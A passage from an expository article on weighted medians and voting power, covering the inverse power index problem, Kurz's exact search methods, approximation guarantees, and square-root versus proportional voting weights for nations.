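The averaged medians are more robust than the weighted mean but much less robust than the plain median. Both φ and ψ̃ are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for the averaged medians and the weighted mean, so these measures do not distinguish the two rules. On the scale from 0 to 1, expert 1 can always move the weighted mean by 0.5. Expert 1 can move the averaged medians by 0.3 plus 0.6 times the distance between the other two reports, which also averages 0.5 but is smaller when the others agree.

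The plain median should therefore have as large a share as possible. With three agents, its share can be at most three times the smallest target, or 0.6 here.

With more agents, we can sometimes avoid dictators. For example, 80% of the median with weights 2, 1, 1 and 1 plus 20% of the unweighted median of the last three agents gives the target (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). No single report can then move the outcome outside the range of the other reports. But we can only avoid dictators if no agent's target importance exceeds 1 − 2/n, because in a median without a dictator, an agent is never the pivot when it comes first or last in the order.

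### Searching for the best weights

If the outcome has to be a single median, the task is to find the weights whose importances come closest to the target. For weighted medians, φ equals the Shapley-Shubik index, so this is a case of the inverse power index problem in voting theory.

A natural method is to start with weights equal to the target, calculate the indices, raise the weights of agents whose index is too low, and repeat. Kurz reports that such a method by Dennis Leech works well in practice unless there are few agents. The method relies on the index changing smoothly with the weights, which is far from true in small bodies. In the European Economic Community of 1957, the six members had 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1 votes, and a proposal needed 12. Luxembourg, with one vote, was a null agent. With a quota of 11, its index would have been 0.1, the same as that of Belgium, which had two votes.

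*Solving Weighted Voting Game Design Problems Optimally* (2012) develops an exhaustive search, which is feasible when there are few agents. If we ignore the agents' labels, there are 1,111 weighted games with six agents, 2,730,164 with eight and 989,913,344 with nine. A search for a weighted median only has to cover the constant-sum games, which are far fewer.

Kurz's 2012 paper gives the first exact method that does not go through the whole list. It turns the problem into an integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers:

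- Each coalition has an unknown that is 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses.
- Adding an agent to a winning coalition must leave it winning.
- The weights of a winning coalition must add up to at least q, and those of a losing one to at most q − 1.
- The program minimises the summed absolute difference between the Shapley-Shubik indices and the target.

This works because the index is a weighted sum of swings, and each swing is a difference between two of the unknowns. Normalising makes the Penrose-Banzhaf index non-linear, so for that index Kurz asks whether some game has an error of at most α. He then narrows down the smallest possible α by repeatedly halving the search interval.

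Kurz tested the method on the largest members of the European Union, with targets proportional to the square roots of their populations.

| Members | Smallest error found | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.069 | 0.04 seconds |
| 7 | 0.038 | 0.4 seconds |
| 9 | 0.007 | 50 seconds |
| 10 | 0.005 | 29 minutes |
| 11 | 0.004 | 69 hours |

The error falls as the number of games grows, but the computation soon takes too long. The program also chooses the quota, so the resulting rule may not be a median. For seven members, the best weights are 9, 8, 7, 7, 6, 5 and 4, with a quota of 18 out of 46. When applied to numbers, this rule adopts the highest value that members with 39% of the weight support, so its outcomes tend to be above the median. To get a median, one can require that exactly one of each coalition and its complement wins.

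### Approximation with a guarantee

There is probably no fast method for finding weights that reach the target importance exactly. Diakonikolas and Pavlou prove in *On the Complexity of the Inverse Semivalue Problem for Weighted Voting Games* (2018) that, for both indices, this problem lies outside the polynomial hierarchy, a large family of problem classes that includes NP, unless the hierarchy collapses to one of its levels. Even checking a proposed solution is hard, because it requires computing the exact indices of a weighted game.

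*The Inverse Shapley Value Problem* (De, Diakonikolas and Servedio, 2012) had already given the first efficient approximation with a proven guarantee. Its algorithm starts with all weights at zero. At each step, it measures the correlation between each agent's vote and the result, and adjusts the weight of an agent whose correlation is too far from the one the target implies. It stops when all the correlations are close enough. The proof shows that few coalitions have a total weight very close to the quota, so small remaining errors change few results.

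If some weighted game with a quota that is not too extreme has indices very close to the target, the algorithm finds, with high probability, a game whose indices are within any chosen distance ε of the first game's. For a fixed ε, the running time is a fixed power of the number of agents n, but it grows exponentially as ε shrinks. If a suitable game has small whole-number weights, a faster version guarantees an error of at most n^(−1/8).

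This second guarantee is weak for realistic numbers of agents. With 1,000 agents, n^(−1/8) is 0.42 on the scale De and colleagues use, where the indices sum to two, or 0.21 when they sum to one. The error here is the square root of the summed squared differences between the target and achieved indices. If no agent's target exceeds 4%, equal weights already give an error below 0.2.

*Reconstructing weighted voting schemes from partial information about their power indices* (Bennett, De and colleagues, 2020) extends the approach to targets for only some of the agents. For example, a charter might fix the founders' power and leave the other agents' power unspecified. For a fixed error, the method takes polynomial time for the Penrose-Banzhaf index and slightly more than polynomial time for the Shapley-Shubik index.

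In practice, it is often possible to get very close to the target, though without any guarantee. *Are weighted games sufficiently good for binary voting?* (2020) considers the EU's voting rule under the Lisbon Treaty, which combines several conditions. An exact search is infeasible, but there is a weighted game whose indices differ from those of the actual rule by less than 0.00001 in total.

### How far importance can stray from weight

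A search is unnecessary if weights equal to the target importances already produce nearly the right importances. These weights can be far off when a few agents are large. *Approximating power by weights* (Kurz, 2018) describes a company whose three main shareholders own 35%, 34% and 17%, while small investors own the other 14%. Any two of the main shareholders have a majority, so each has an importance of 1/3 and the small investors have none. The absolute differences between shares and importances add up to 0.33.

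No other index could avoid such gaps. The earlier weights of 49%, 49% and 2% describe the same game as three equal weights, so any index must assign the same values to both. The two sets of weights differ by 0.63 in total, so those values must be at least 0.31 away from one of them.

The gap shrinks when every agent is small. Abraham Neyman proved in 1982 that the summed difference between the weights and the Shapley-Shubik indices tends to zero as the largest weight does, provided that the quota is not too close to 0 or 1. Neyman's theorem does not say how small the weights must be. Kurz (2018), in *A note on limit results for the Penrose-Banzhaf index*, conjectures an explicit bound,

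summed difference ≤ 5Δ / min(q, 1 − q),

where Δ is the largest weight and q the quota, both as shares of the total weight. For a median, this is about 10Δ, so if no agent has more than 1% of the weight, the difference would be at most about 0.1. The conjecture holds for all weighted games with up to nine agents, if one represents each game by its smallest whole-number weights. *Bounds for the diameter of the weight polytope* (2018) shows that a bound based only on Δ and q can improve on this form by at most a constant factor.

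The Penrose-Banzhaf index has no such bound. Suppose one shareholder has 242 votes, 2,662 others have one vote each, and half the votes are enough to win. The large shareholder has 8.3% of the votes and a Shapley-Shubik index of 9.1%, but its normalised Penrose-Banzhaf index is above 99%. Kurz shows that in games of this kind, the large shareholder's share of the votes can tend to zero while its normalised index tends to one.

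*Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, 2021) gives a bound that does not require small weights. If votes are whole numbers, the agents with more than one vote have a joint Shapley-Shubik index of at most twice their joint share of the votes. The factor of two cannot be lowered. With a quota of 100, an agent with 100 votes facing 99 agents with one vote each is a dictator, so its index is 1, although it has only just over half of the votes. There is no limit to how small the index can be relative to the share of votes. If every agent must agree, an agent with 900 votes has an index of 1/100, the same as each of 99 agents with one vote.

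For a median with many small agents, it is therefore reasonable to set the weights equal to the target importances and then check the result. If the weights are fixed, one can still adjust the quota. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) does this for the Board of Governors of the International Monetary Fund, using the normalised Penrose-Banzhaf index.

### Voting weights for nations

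Choosing weights requires a target importance for each agent, and the fair target is not always the obvious one. In *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2017) ask how much weight the delegates of differently sized nations should have so that every citizen has the same influence. An earlier version, *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* (2012), gives the following model.

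Each citizen has a preferred policy on an interval, such as a level of subsidy. A nation's delegate adopts the median of its citizens' preferences, and the assembly adopts the weighted median of the delegates' positions. A citizen determines the outcome if their preference is the national median and their delegate's position is the assembly's weighted median. In a nation with nᵢ citizens, each citizen's preference has probability 1/nᵢ of being the national median. For all citizens to have equal influence, a delegate's chance of being the weighted median must therefore be proportional to nᵢ.

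Weights proportional to population may not achieve this, because a delegate's chance also depends on where its position tends to lie. If all citizens' preferences are independent and have the same distribution, a large nation's median varies less than a small one's. Its standard deviation is proportional to 1/√nᵢ, so a nation with four times the population typically has a median half as far from the centre.

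With many delegates, the assembly's weighted median almost always falls very close to the centre, so only delegates near the centre have a realistic chance of being decisive. A delegate's chance of being near the centre is proportional to the density of its position there, which is proportional to √nᵢ. Among the delegates near the centre, all orders are about equally likely, so each one's chance of being decisive is roughly proportional to its weight. A delegate's overall probability of being decisive is therefore roughly proportional to wᵢ · √nᵢ. For that probability to be proportional to nᵢ, the weight wᵢ must be proportional to √nᵢ.

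Penrose reached a square root rule for yes-or-no votes in 1946, but for a different reason. In his model, a citizen's chance of deciding the national vote is inversely proportional to the square root of the population, so the delegate's power only needs to grow with that square root. When the policies form an interval, the delegate's chance of being decisive must grow in proportion to the population, and part of that growth comes from the delegate's central position.

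The conclusion changes if citizens of the same nation tend to agree. Suppose each preference is the sum of a national component with variance σ_H² and an individual one with variance σ_G². If both are normally distributed, the variance of the delegate's position is approximately

σ_H² + πσ_G² / (2nᵢ).

The second term is tiny in a nation of millions, so even a small σ_H² makes the delegates' positions about equally variable. Large nations then lose their central position, and weights must be proportional to population. The next table compares a nation of four million citizens with one of one million.

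| σ_H as a share of σ_G | Correlation between two compatriots | Fair ratio of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 2.94 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 3.98 |

The square root rule thus depends on almost perfect independence. Kurz and colleagues found the same rapid change when they simulated an assembly with the populations of the EU's 27 members at the time.

These results for weights assume many nations. A second theorem covers any number of nations, provided the differences between them are large, and any quota from one half up to, but not including, unanimity. A delegate's chance of being decisive then approaches its Shapley-Shubik index, so the indices, rather than the weights, should be proportional to population. Finding suitable weights is again the inverse problem, which may have no good solution for a small assembly. For example, with three nations and a simple majority,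 the delegates must have equal importance unless one is a dictator.

Kurz and colleagues make no specific recommendation for the EU, whose Council weights in 2012 roughly followed a square root rule. They find it plausible that citizens of the same nation agree to some extent, since they share a language, a history and traditions, but accept that there may be reasons to ignore this when designing a lasting constitution. They also suggest that weights could vary by policy area. Square root weights may suit competition policy, where national differences may be small or unstable, while proportional weights may suit fisheries, where some members are islands and others have no coast.
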